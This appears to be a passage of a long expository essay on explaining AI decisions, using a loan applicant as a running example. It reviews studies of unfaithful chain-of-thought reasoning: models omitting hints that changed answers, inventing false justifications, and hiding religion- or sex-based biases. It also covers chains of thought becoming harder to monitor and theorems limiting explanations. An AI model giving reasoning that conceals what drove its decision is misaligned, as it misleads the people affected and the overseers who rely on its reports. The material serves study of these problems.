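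A bank could use this method on its loan officers. It would train an opaque model to predict their decisions, revise a readable rule until it predicted them as well as the model did, and then use only the rule. But even a rule that fit well would be an as-if model, which predicts the officers' decisions but might not describe how they make them. The weighted average replaced a step-by-step rule because it predicted the participants' choices better, though nobody observed them averaging anything.

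### Does resemblance cost accuracy?

Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why a system held to human reasoning must make worse decisions than one that isn't, and they cite the kidney results as early evidence that it needn't. But accuracy in the kidney study meant agreement with the participant. No later event reveals which patient should have had the kidney, so a model that captures a person's reasoning better can hardly become less accurate by that standard. Loan decisions, by contrast, can be checked against whether the borrower repays. The kidney results therefore don't show how much accuracy, if any, a bank would lose by using a system that reasons like a person.

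Chess also has a standard of good play that doesn't depend on what people do. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a neural network trained on millions of online games to predict the next move of a human player at a given level, including mistakes. It predicted about half of the moves, more than leading chess engines did, but those engines would beat it easily. Maia doesn't search through future positions as they do, because the team found that searching made its predictions of human moves worse.

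Maia copies people's chess moves, including their blunders, so it plays worse than the best engines. Keswani and colleagues want to copy an idealised user instead, and such a system could keep a player's considerations while leaving out the blunders. It would probably still play worse than the best engines, which would beat even human players with unlimited time. The loss in performance may be much smaller for loan decisions, where simple rules often come close to the best models.

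Training image-recognition models to judge similarity more as people do has improved their performance. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a model to imitate people's choices when picking the odd one out of three pictures. They used this model to label a much larger set of pictures, then trained other vision models on the result. Those models agreed more with people about which things are alike, and did better on several tests with few examples or unfamiliar kinds of image. The training taught them to match human judgments of similarity, but not to follow the steps by which people reach those judgments.

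Some researchers want a machine to copy human errors. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) describes an algorithm that stores each past situation with the action taken and the result. In a new situation, it retrieves similar cases and estimates the value of each option from their results, weighted by how likely each case is to be retrieved. It then chooses the option with the highest value.

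Suppose a loan officer remembers two borrowers like the current applicant. One repaid and earned the bank $3,000, and the other defaulted and cost it $10,000. If he recalls the repayment with a probability of 0.8 and the default with a probability of 0.2, lending is worth (0.8 × 3,000) − (0.2 × 10,000) = $400, so he lends. Then a default elsewhere makes the remembered default easier to recall, and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. Lending is now worth −$900, so he refuses, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

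Gonzalez wants models that reproduce human decisions, including the errors, so that software can predict when people are about to make a mistake and help them avoid it. She cites cybersecurity research in which defensive algorithms did better when they used accurate predictions of human choices than when they assumed that people are rational. Similarly, a model of a loan officer's memory could warn him that he is overreacting to a recent default. That model would have to reproduce his errors, whereas a system that makes the decision in his place should leave them out.

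### Whose reasoning, and in how much detail?

Keswani and colleagues mostly have the user in mind, such as a doctor who delegates a decision. The decision subject may want something else. Our loan applicant, for example, gains little from a system that reasons like a loan officer if she considers loan officers unfair. The survey does not separate these positions. Its question about "your eligibility for parole or bail" puts the participant in the defendant's place, while its question about job applications to "your company" puts the participant in the employer's.

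Users also disagree with each other, although some disagreements matter less than others. Keswani and colleagues describe a study in which military medics were willing to delegate decisions about the wounded to colleagues who would accept more or less personal risk than they would, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put his own group first. A system might therefore need to match its users exactly on a few points and only approximately on the rest.

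Researchers also have to choose the level of detail at which a system must resemble a person. Da Pelo and colleagues quote a joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another, "or preferably the same, cat". A perfect copy of a loan officer would be as hard to understand as the loan officer. Keswani and colleagues favour the level of conscious considerations, but this still leaves many choices open. Radiologists may care about fine details of an image, while specialists in internal medicine look at test results and the patient's circumstances.

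Listing the facts a person considers may not be enough either. Patrzyk and colleagues discuss a picture of one person about to kill another. A program that reasons only about goals would infer that the killer wants the victim dead. A human viewer would ask whether this is a murder or a legal execution, which depends on the killer's role and duties. The program would treat a sheriff and a contract killer alike because they have the same goal.

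Even one person doing one task can give researchers conflicting evidence. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour elite universities. Machine learning researchers have usually trusted choices over statements, which here would automate a preference she disowns. Trusting her statement is also risky because people can be wrong about their reasons or give the ones that sound best. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decisions.

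That is sensible, but if she chooses educational diversity, the system will reason as she wishes she did rather than as she does, and a test against her past decisions will count every improvement as an error. Her wishes may change too. In some studies of paired choices, participants said they did not know at first how they wanted to decide and worked it out as they went along. The model that best fits a person's choices can also change over time.

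## Do the reasons a language model writes out show how it decided?

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary prose, which makes it seem both explainable and human-like. Suppose a fourth bank gives one our applicant's figures and her letter about the hospital bill. The model writes, as a careful loan officer might, that her debts are half her income, that her insurer will pay $10,000 of them next month, and that she can afford the rest. Then it recommends the loan. These reasons explain the decision only if they reflect what produced the recommendation.

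### How a chain of thought comes about

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far through a stack of layers that carry out a huge number of calculations. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. When the model gets to the recommendation, that text includes its own sentence about the insurer, so the sentence can affect what it recommends.

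The text a language model writes never shows the calculations behind each token. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* retells a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University, in which someone solving a problem at a whiteboard loses their memory every ten seconds and can write down only one word before each lapse. The words help them reach the solution but don't record the thinking that led to each word. Similarly, a chain of thought can be useful or even essential to the model and still omit much of what determined the answer.

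Most of the newest systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training mainly rewards correct final answers and leaves the chain ungraded. The training therefore does less to make the chain look good than the answer, and the chain may include things the answer would leave out. But the training doesn't reward the model for giving a complete record of its reasons.

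### Planting a hint

The standard test of whether a chain of thought is faithful has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They first showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always A, which made the models more likely to choose A on new questions. In their written reasoning, the models gave other grounds for the choice. TecnoAndroid gives the example of a quiz question about the capital of Australia in which Sydney is option A. The model might choose Sydney and give the city's fame as the reason.

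Both models are long out of date, but Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the models often made up false arguments for those answers.

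Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

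These percentages cover only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, so they don't show that most written reasoning is false. They also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A hint can also shape the reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a hint might lead a model to generate arguments for option C, which then lead it to choose C. The chain would report a real step in the process but omit the hint that prompted it. Exame describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that compared the hint test with other measures of faithfulness. For some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed the other measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns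 that training to improve a model's score on one measure may not improve its score on another.

Models also write unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13 percent for some commercial models but was only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. However, a model that almost never contradicts itself in this way can still fail to mention most of the hints that influence its answers.

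Many reasoning models produce two texts, the "thinking" and a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both for words that would suggest the model had noticed the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines this gap. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Keywords are weak evidence for this, since a model may repeat a hint without relying on it. But the gap matters to our applicant, because the bank would probably send her only the answer.

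### Loans, jobs and admissions

Decisions about people differ greatly from multiple-choice questions with planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Their software suggested factors that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's religion. For each factor, it wrote two versions of each application that differed only in that factor. If the model's decisions differed, the software checked whether its written reasoning cited the factor. The researchers reported a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in at most 30 percent of the pairs where the decisions differed.

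In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one version, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the other it wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra loans. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

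Hidden preferences for women appeared in five of the seven models in loan decisions and in five in hiring decisions. Every hidden effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones.

The software may sometimes have changed more than intended when rewriting an application. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore had another model check the rewrites, and dropped 42 percent of the proposed factors. The model that judged whether the reasoning cited a factor agreed with human judgment in 84 percent of a sample. The team also instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, and the method detected 85 percent of these planted biases.

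Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' race and sex far more often than the other models. Sometimes it added that the information was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test counts such a dismissal as a mention, so a model could pass by falsely denying that the information influenced its decision.

Most of the hidden effects were between 2 and 6 points, so for most applicants the factor made no difference. But an applicant can't tell from her own letter whether she is one of the exceptions. The ratio of debt to income is a reasonable reason in both versions of the Claude decision, and the problem is visible only when someone compares them. A bank can make this comparison by running altered applications, as it would to produce a counterfactual explanation, without having to trust the chain of thought.

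Looking for prejudice in a model's written reasoning is a poor way to tell whether its output is biased. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only loosely correlated with bias in the output.

### Predicting the next decision

The hint test looks for omissions, and an explanation with omissions can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. One of their tasks was to judge from census facts whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model gave its answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted what the first would answer about a similar person, who differed in one or two facts. It predicted once without seeing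 the explanation and once after seeing it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 0.30. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation of its decision also helped more than one written by another model, even a stronger model that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some access to their own workings.

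Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models used as predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

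These results are compatible with the loan results. A preference that changes four decisions in a hundred hardly affects how well anyone can predict the other 96, so an explanation can score well without mentioning the preference. Prediction is also an as-if test, like the tests of the kidney models, so a high gain doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's actual steps.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

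Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at the calculations themselves. They traced which internal signals led Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to its answers. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95, and they found two routes running in parallel:

- One route estimated the sum roughly, as something near 92.
- The other used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

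Together, these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This explanation is human-like, since children learn that method at school, and the arithmetic is correct. But the trace showed no such procedure, and the process it did show was not human-like.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to add through whatever internal adjustments made its answers more accurate. People also misreport their reasons, but they didn't learn to add this way.

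To check that the last-digit route affected answers, the team altered it while the model was completing the year in a citation, a task in which the same route was active. The correct year was 1995. When the team replaced the signal for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

The model explained the addition after it had answered, so this was a post hoc explanation and not a chain of thought. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could have used those words to reach the answer. The tracing method works on a simplified copy of the model, and it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

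In another of the researchers' cases, the written reasons matched the internal steps much better. They described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Its internal signals represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named, and its written reasons named it too. When the researchers suppressed those signals, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would point to a different illness. So a model's written reasons can be right about an important step, but a doctor who had only the text could not tell this case from the addition example.

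### When the model needs the writing

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model's chain of thought is more likely to show how it reached its answer when the problem is hard. In one pass through its layers, a model can carry out only a limited number of successive steps. Results from later layers can return to earlier ones only through text that the model writes and then reads, so long enough reasoning has to go through the text. People can usually follow that text because models learned to write from human language. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which Korbak and colleagues consider much less reliable.

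Experiments that alter the chain of thought broadly support the distinction. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and inserted mistakes, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, and links the influence of the written steps to the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

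This is less reassuring for loans than for mathematics. A model may need written steps to add up a year of irregular payslips, but it probably doesn't need them to form an impression of whether an applicant is reliable, and her religion or tone could influence that impression. Korbak and colleagues stress that even on hard tasks, some of the relevant reasoning may never be written down.

Developers can make a model's written reasoning determine its answer by having the model write a computer program, which ordinary software then runs. Young describes such a method by Qing Lyu and colleagues. The program accurately shows how the software reached the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The method is also of little use for questions that nobody can turn into code, such as whether to believe a letter.

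Training can also make chains of thought less informative. Korbak and colleagues warn that if developers reward chains for looking acceptable, the chains may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. If a lender penalised every mention of religion during training, its model might stop mentioning religion even though religion still affected its decisions.

In September, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor was. Inc. Russia has since described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which found that newer models are increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out detailed steps. The causes included greater ability, design choices and the cost of long chains. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which send text through the same layers several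 times, allowing more steps between written words. Safety researchers told the magazine they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The argument from necessity would then apply to fewer decisions.

### What a model is able to report

If less of the reasoning reaches the page, researchers may have to look for it inside the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic searched for the internal signals that a model could put into words. At each layer, a model's state is a long list of numbers, and the state at the last layer determines the next word. The researchers calculated how a small change in an earlier state would affect the final state, both at that point and later in the text:

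J = E[ ∂(final state) / ∂(earlier state) ]

They averaged this over a thousand texts, and E denotes that average. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to put into words, not just what it is about to write in one text. Applying J to a state gives a short list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the instructions or the output.

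Only a small part of the model's activity is available in this form. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked this part, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. A model therefore seems able to report the signals it uses for deliberate reasoning, but not the much larger volume of other processing. A preference for formal letters might belong to either part. The method is approximate and works best for concepts that fit in a single token.

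The findings help a little with a problem Keswani and colleagues raised about constitutional AI, which is how to check whether a principle that a model cites made any difference. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared among its internal signals. When the researchers removed those signals, most of the improvement disappeared. This is evidence, independent of the model's own account, that the principles were affecting what it did. But only someone with access to the model's internal states can run such a check, which excludes our applicant and probably also the bank, if it rents its model from a developer.

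## Can an explanation be short, complete and true of an accurate system?

Every kind of explanation for an opaque system so far has left something out. A LIME formula holds only near one applicant, and a chain of thought can omit the fact that changed the decision. Better methods might fix this, or there might be a limit that no method can get past. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that there is a limit. They prove that these four conditions cannot all hold together:

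- The system works in a complex environment, where no short rule leads from the inputs to the right outputs.
- The system performs well.
- People can understand the explanation of the system.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only feature attribution, but this one covers explanations of any form. How much this theorem matters for decisions about loans or prison sentences depends on what its four conditions mean.

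### Complexity, performance and length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Suzuki and Wang use the complexity of the right output given the input, so the program can read the input without it counting toward the program's length. If the right output is a copy of the input, this complexity is close to zero however long the output is. The choice of programming language changes the figure by at most a fixed amount.

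Performance is measured here by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the system gave to the right output. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. A system that was certain and right scores 0 bits.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This standard concerns only outputs, so even an as-if model would meet it if it matched the system everywhere.

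"Interpretable" is harder to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They calculate that a person could read about 4 billion bits a year, reading day and night. A small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when heavily compressed. Its published parameters and code are a completely faithful explanation of it, but would take seven years to read.

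A short explanation can still be unusable. The rules of chess, plus an instruction to search every continuation, fit on a page and completely determine perfect play, but nobody could carry out the search. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their analysis ignores how long a program takes to run.

Their theorem states that, on average,

log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right output given the input

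All quantities are in bits, and the inequality holds up to a constant and a small term that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

Suppose the fourth bank has its language model write a detailed report on each applicant, and the shortest program that turns our applicant's file into the right report is 10,000 bits long. The table leaves out the small terms and is calculated at 7 bits per character.

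| | Log perplexity | Shortest possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model** | 9,500 bits | 500 bits (about 70 characters) |
| **Good model** | 3,000 bits | 7,000 bits (1,000 characters) |

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that reconstructs the right report from the applicant's file. Anyone who has the explanation and the file can calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible report. They can then give every report a code, with shorter codes for more probable reports, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. The code for the right report is about as long as the log perplexity, which is 3,000 bits for the good model. With the explanation and this code, the program can reconstruct the report from the file. If the explanation were only 2,000 bits long, the program would be about 5,000 bits long. This is impossible, because the shortest program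 that can reconstruct the report from the file is about 10,000 bits long.

### One decision and a million

The right output for a single loan decision is "yes" or "no", and a tiny program can print either, so the complexity is about one bit plus a constant. The inequality would hold even if the explanation were empty, so it places no useful limit on how briefly the bank could explain our applicant's refusal. Suzuki and Wang mostly have text and image generators in mind, and they do not list this limitation.

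An output's complexity can never be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the output. So for any one input, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output. Anyone who could read the fourth bank's report could also read a 1,000-character explanation of it. But a book-length text could require a book-length explanation. An uncompressed photograph with a million pixels is 24 million bits long, and if most of those bits were irreducible, the explanation could take days to read.

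An explanation of the whole system has to cover every input. Suzuki and Wang point out that it must therefore be about as long as the longest explanation needed for any single input. For yes-or-no decisions, this minimum length is almost nothing, but it can be much higher if we treat a million applications as one input and the million right decisions as one output. The complexity of that output could be as high as a million bits.

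Complexity that comes from noise, which Rudin considers typical of data about people, does not make explanations longer. Suppose a tenth of applicants default, and nothing in their applications indicates which ones. Recording who defaulted takes about 469,000 bits. But the best possible model, which gives everyone a 10 percent risk, also has a log perplexity of about 469,000 bits. The two cancel out, so the explanation can be a single sentence saying that everyone has a 10 percent risk. Suzuki and Wang show more generally that a bound based only on unavoidable uncertainty gives no information about the length of explanations.

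Predictable patterns that have no short description make explanations longer. Suppose the million right decisions have a complexity of 400,000 bits, and a good model has a log perplexity of 100,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of the model would need at least 300,000 bits, or about 43,000 characters. At normal speed, a person could read that in less than an hour, but such dense text would be far harder to follow than ordinary prose.

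Nobody can calculate whether real loan decisions contain such patterns, because no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Even for language, Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that the environment is complex. Their evidence is that programs wrote poor text until very large models were built, which suggests that no short program can write well.

The theorem limits explanations more if they must also account for what happened inside the system. Suzuki and Wang note that one can count a system's internal numbers as part of its output. A neural network's output for a single refusal would then be very long, and an explanation that let someone recover all of it would probably be very long too. The bank could still truthfully describe some of the steps.

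### How many questions would a tree need?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, as LIME's formula does. A perfect imitation must have the same Kolmogorov complexity as the model, so anything simpler gives a different output for at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes a function, because two functions with identical outputs have the same shortest program.

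Rao's result does not limit Rudin's proposal, because a bank that starts with a simple model has no complicated one to imitate. Suzuki and Wang's theorem does limit it, because a simple model must perform worse in a complex environment.

Rao also shows that the complexity of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features, even if the model's output changes only gradually. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives 100 combinations for two features and 100 billion billion for twenty. In the worst case, an explanation has to cover each combination separately. Many models are much easier to explain. For example, a weighted sum of twenty features needs only twenty weights.

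Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask how well a decision tree can imitate a yes-or-no classifier. They allow small errors and measure a tree by its depth, the largest number of questions it asks about any case. Suppose an opaque model approves exactly those applicants who fall inside a circle on a chart of income against debt. There are three possibilities:

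- If the tree can ask only about income, it can't separate two applicants who earn the same but have different debts. No number of questions will make it accurate for every population of applicants.
- If each question can draw any straight line across the chart, a tree can get as close to the circle as anyone likes. But the more closely applicants crowd around the edge of the circle, the more questions it may need, and no limit holds for every population.
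- If nobody falls in a narrow band just outside the circle, a polygon fits inside the gap. With a band a tenth as wide as the circle's radius, an octagon is enough, so eight questions classify everyone correctly. With a band a hundredth as wide, a regular polygon needs 23 sides.

Bressan and colleagues prove that these are the only possibilities if the questions come from a suitably simple family. If any limit on the number of questions based on accuracy holds for every population, then some fixed number is enough for every level of accuracy, so the number never has to rise slowly as the tree becomes more accurate. The proof uses a majority vote to combine a fixed number of shallow trees, which do somewhat better than guessing on every population, into one accurate tree.

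A fixed number can still be enormous. Banks record incomes and debts in whole dollars up to some maximum, so there are finitely many possible applicants, and a large enough tree could separate them all. Any model that uses only these figures would therefore belong to the third group, even though the tree would be too large for anyone to read. Bressan and colleagues leave open how to find the trees. Their result covers only explanations of whole models, so it does not limit explanations of single decisions.

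### Explaining most of the decisions

A bank can also choose to explain only some of its decisions. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which a short rule list decides the cases its rules cover and an opaque model decides the rest. The software builds the list one rule at a time. At each step, it considers only rules that cover enough of the remaining cases and picks the one with the smallest share of mistakes.

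Frost and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. Suppose some list of five rules could decide 80 percent of the training cases and get 3 percent of those wrong. With suitable settings, their algorithm will then find a list of at most 20 rules that decides at least 40 percent of the cases and gets at most 12 percent of those wrong.

In tests on 13 datasets, the lists did much better than this guarantee might suggest. They decided 68.6 percent of cases on average, and the combined system was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model alone. The loss was small partly by design, because each list was the longest that kept the extra error on a validation set within half a percentage point. The share of cases decided is therefore more informative, and it varied widely. On a credit dataset, 28 rules decided 98.4 percent of cases, and on records of criminal defendants,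 15 rules decided 99.9 percent. On heart disease data, a single rule decided only 12.4 percent.

The credit and defendant results fit the argument about noise. The opaque models were right in only 72.3 percent of credit cases and 66.8 percent of defendant cases, and short lists did nearly as well. Decisions like these may be hard to predict and still not need a long explanation. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) found no difference in performance between lists and trees when both decided the same share of cases.

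An applicant whom the list refuses gets a faithful explanation. She can see the rule that applied to her and the earlier ones that did not, and anyone else who fits that description will also be refused. If the list contains only rules for refusing people, meeting any one of them, such as having an income below $15,000, is sufficient reason for refusal. But an applicant whose case goes to the opaque model gets no explanation from the list. Frost and colleagues accept that this approach would be unsuitable where a regulator requires explanations for everyone.

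### What is still possible

If language is as complex as Suzuki and Wang assume, their theorem rules out a short text from which someone could work out everything a good language model would write. In that case, nobody could comply with a law that required such a text. Rao similarly argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error.

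Suzuki and Wang go further and recommend that governments and companies assume AI explanations will continue to be unfaithful, but "incomplete" would be more accurate than "unfaithful". The third bank can tell our applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed $5,000. This is short and exactly true, even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. The theorem is also no excuse for a chain of thought that hides the influence of an applicant's religion, since mentioning it would take one more sentence.

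Giving up completeness can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a simple rule agrees with an opaque model on 99 percent of a million decisions, and the 10,000 exceptions follow no pattern. Listing the exceptions would take about 81,000 bits, so nearly all of a complete explanation would describe 1 percent of the cases. Suzuki and Wang leave for future work the question of how long a partly faithful explanation must be.

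These theorems limit the length or accuracy of descriptions, whatever steps a system follows, so they apply equally to a model that reasons like a loan officer. Suzuki and Wang advise developers to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, but someone still has to decide which parts those are.

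## Are human decisions any easier to explain?

A complete account of how a loan officer decided to refuse our applicant would have to cover the activity of billions of neurons, and nobody expects a bank to provide one. People settle for the officer's reasons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that such reasons should be enough for algorithms too. They support a right to an explanation, but object to a double standard that requires machines to be transparent in ways that no human decider could be.

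### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues start from how little anyone knows about how people make decisions. They quote a researcher who says that lenders rely heavily on the first few seconds of a meeting and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed person has a better chance than a dishevelled one. Sentencing judges can state how much weight they gave each factor, but can't observe the mental process that set those weights. Zerilli and colleagues also cite research that found prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, which leaves much of the judge's reasoning unreviewed.

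They then ask what kind of explanation people need, and take their answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance describes how the parts work together, and the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and goals. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she thinks she spent too much last week and wants to save for a house, those reasons explain her decision well, and a description of her brain would only obscure them.

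Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to resemble the one about Mary. Software need not literally have beliefs, so they look for the nearest equivalent. Their examples, from Binns and colleagues, concern a car insurer. One, a feature attribution, tells a driver which facts raised or lowered her predicted chance of an accident. The other, a counterfactual explanation, tells her that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night. Because the proposal includes feature attributions, it shares their known faults. An officer's stated reasons may be just as unreliable, but that would not make the attributions more reliable.

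In a 2018 report, a committee of Britain's House of Lords found it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues direct their argument against this rule, which they say could keep the best systems out of medicine, law and finance, where human decision-makers don't meet the standard either.

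They would base the standard on what is at stake, whether a person or an algorithm decides. Parole decisions would need regular independent review, while a certificate might be enough for a program that ranks web pages. One objection is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They answer that a supreme court's ruling does too, and that higher stakes should raise the standard for both. Another objection is that committees make human decisions more transparent, because members have to justify their views to each other. In reply, they cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even the empty one that she had to make copies. They admit that this situation differs from a public committee.

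Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for it would probably be justified, since there would be little point in using it otherwise. But they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more *transparent* than people.

### Do people know their own reasons?

The claim that human decision-makers are opaque rests largely on research in psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

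Much of their evidence came from other people's experiments. In 1967, Valins and Ray showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played sounds they took for their own heartbeats. The beat sped up at a slide that preceded an electric shock but stayed steady at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but considered them irrelevant. They had apparently inferred that snakes didn't frighten them much, yet they reported no less fear than the others.

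Bem and McConnell (1970) had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen to do this moved towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion instead, while a control group remembered correctly. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to researchers who had run similar experiments, asking how closely participants' reports matched their behaviour. Only three could still supply a correlation, and all three were close to zero.

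Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused them. This gives the right answer if the real influence was noticeable and plausible. A loan officer would correctly explain rejecting one applicant because of an enormous debt, but would give the wrong reason for rejecting another whose haircut had decided a close case. The language models made a similar mistake when they cited the debt-to-income ratio to explain decisions that a sentence about religion had changed.

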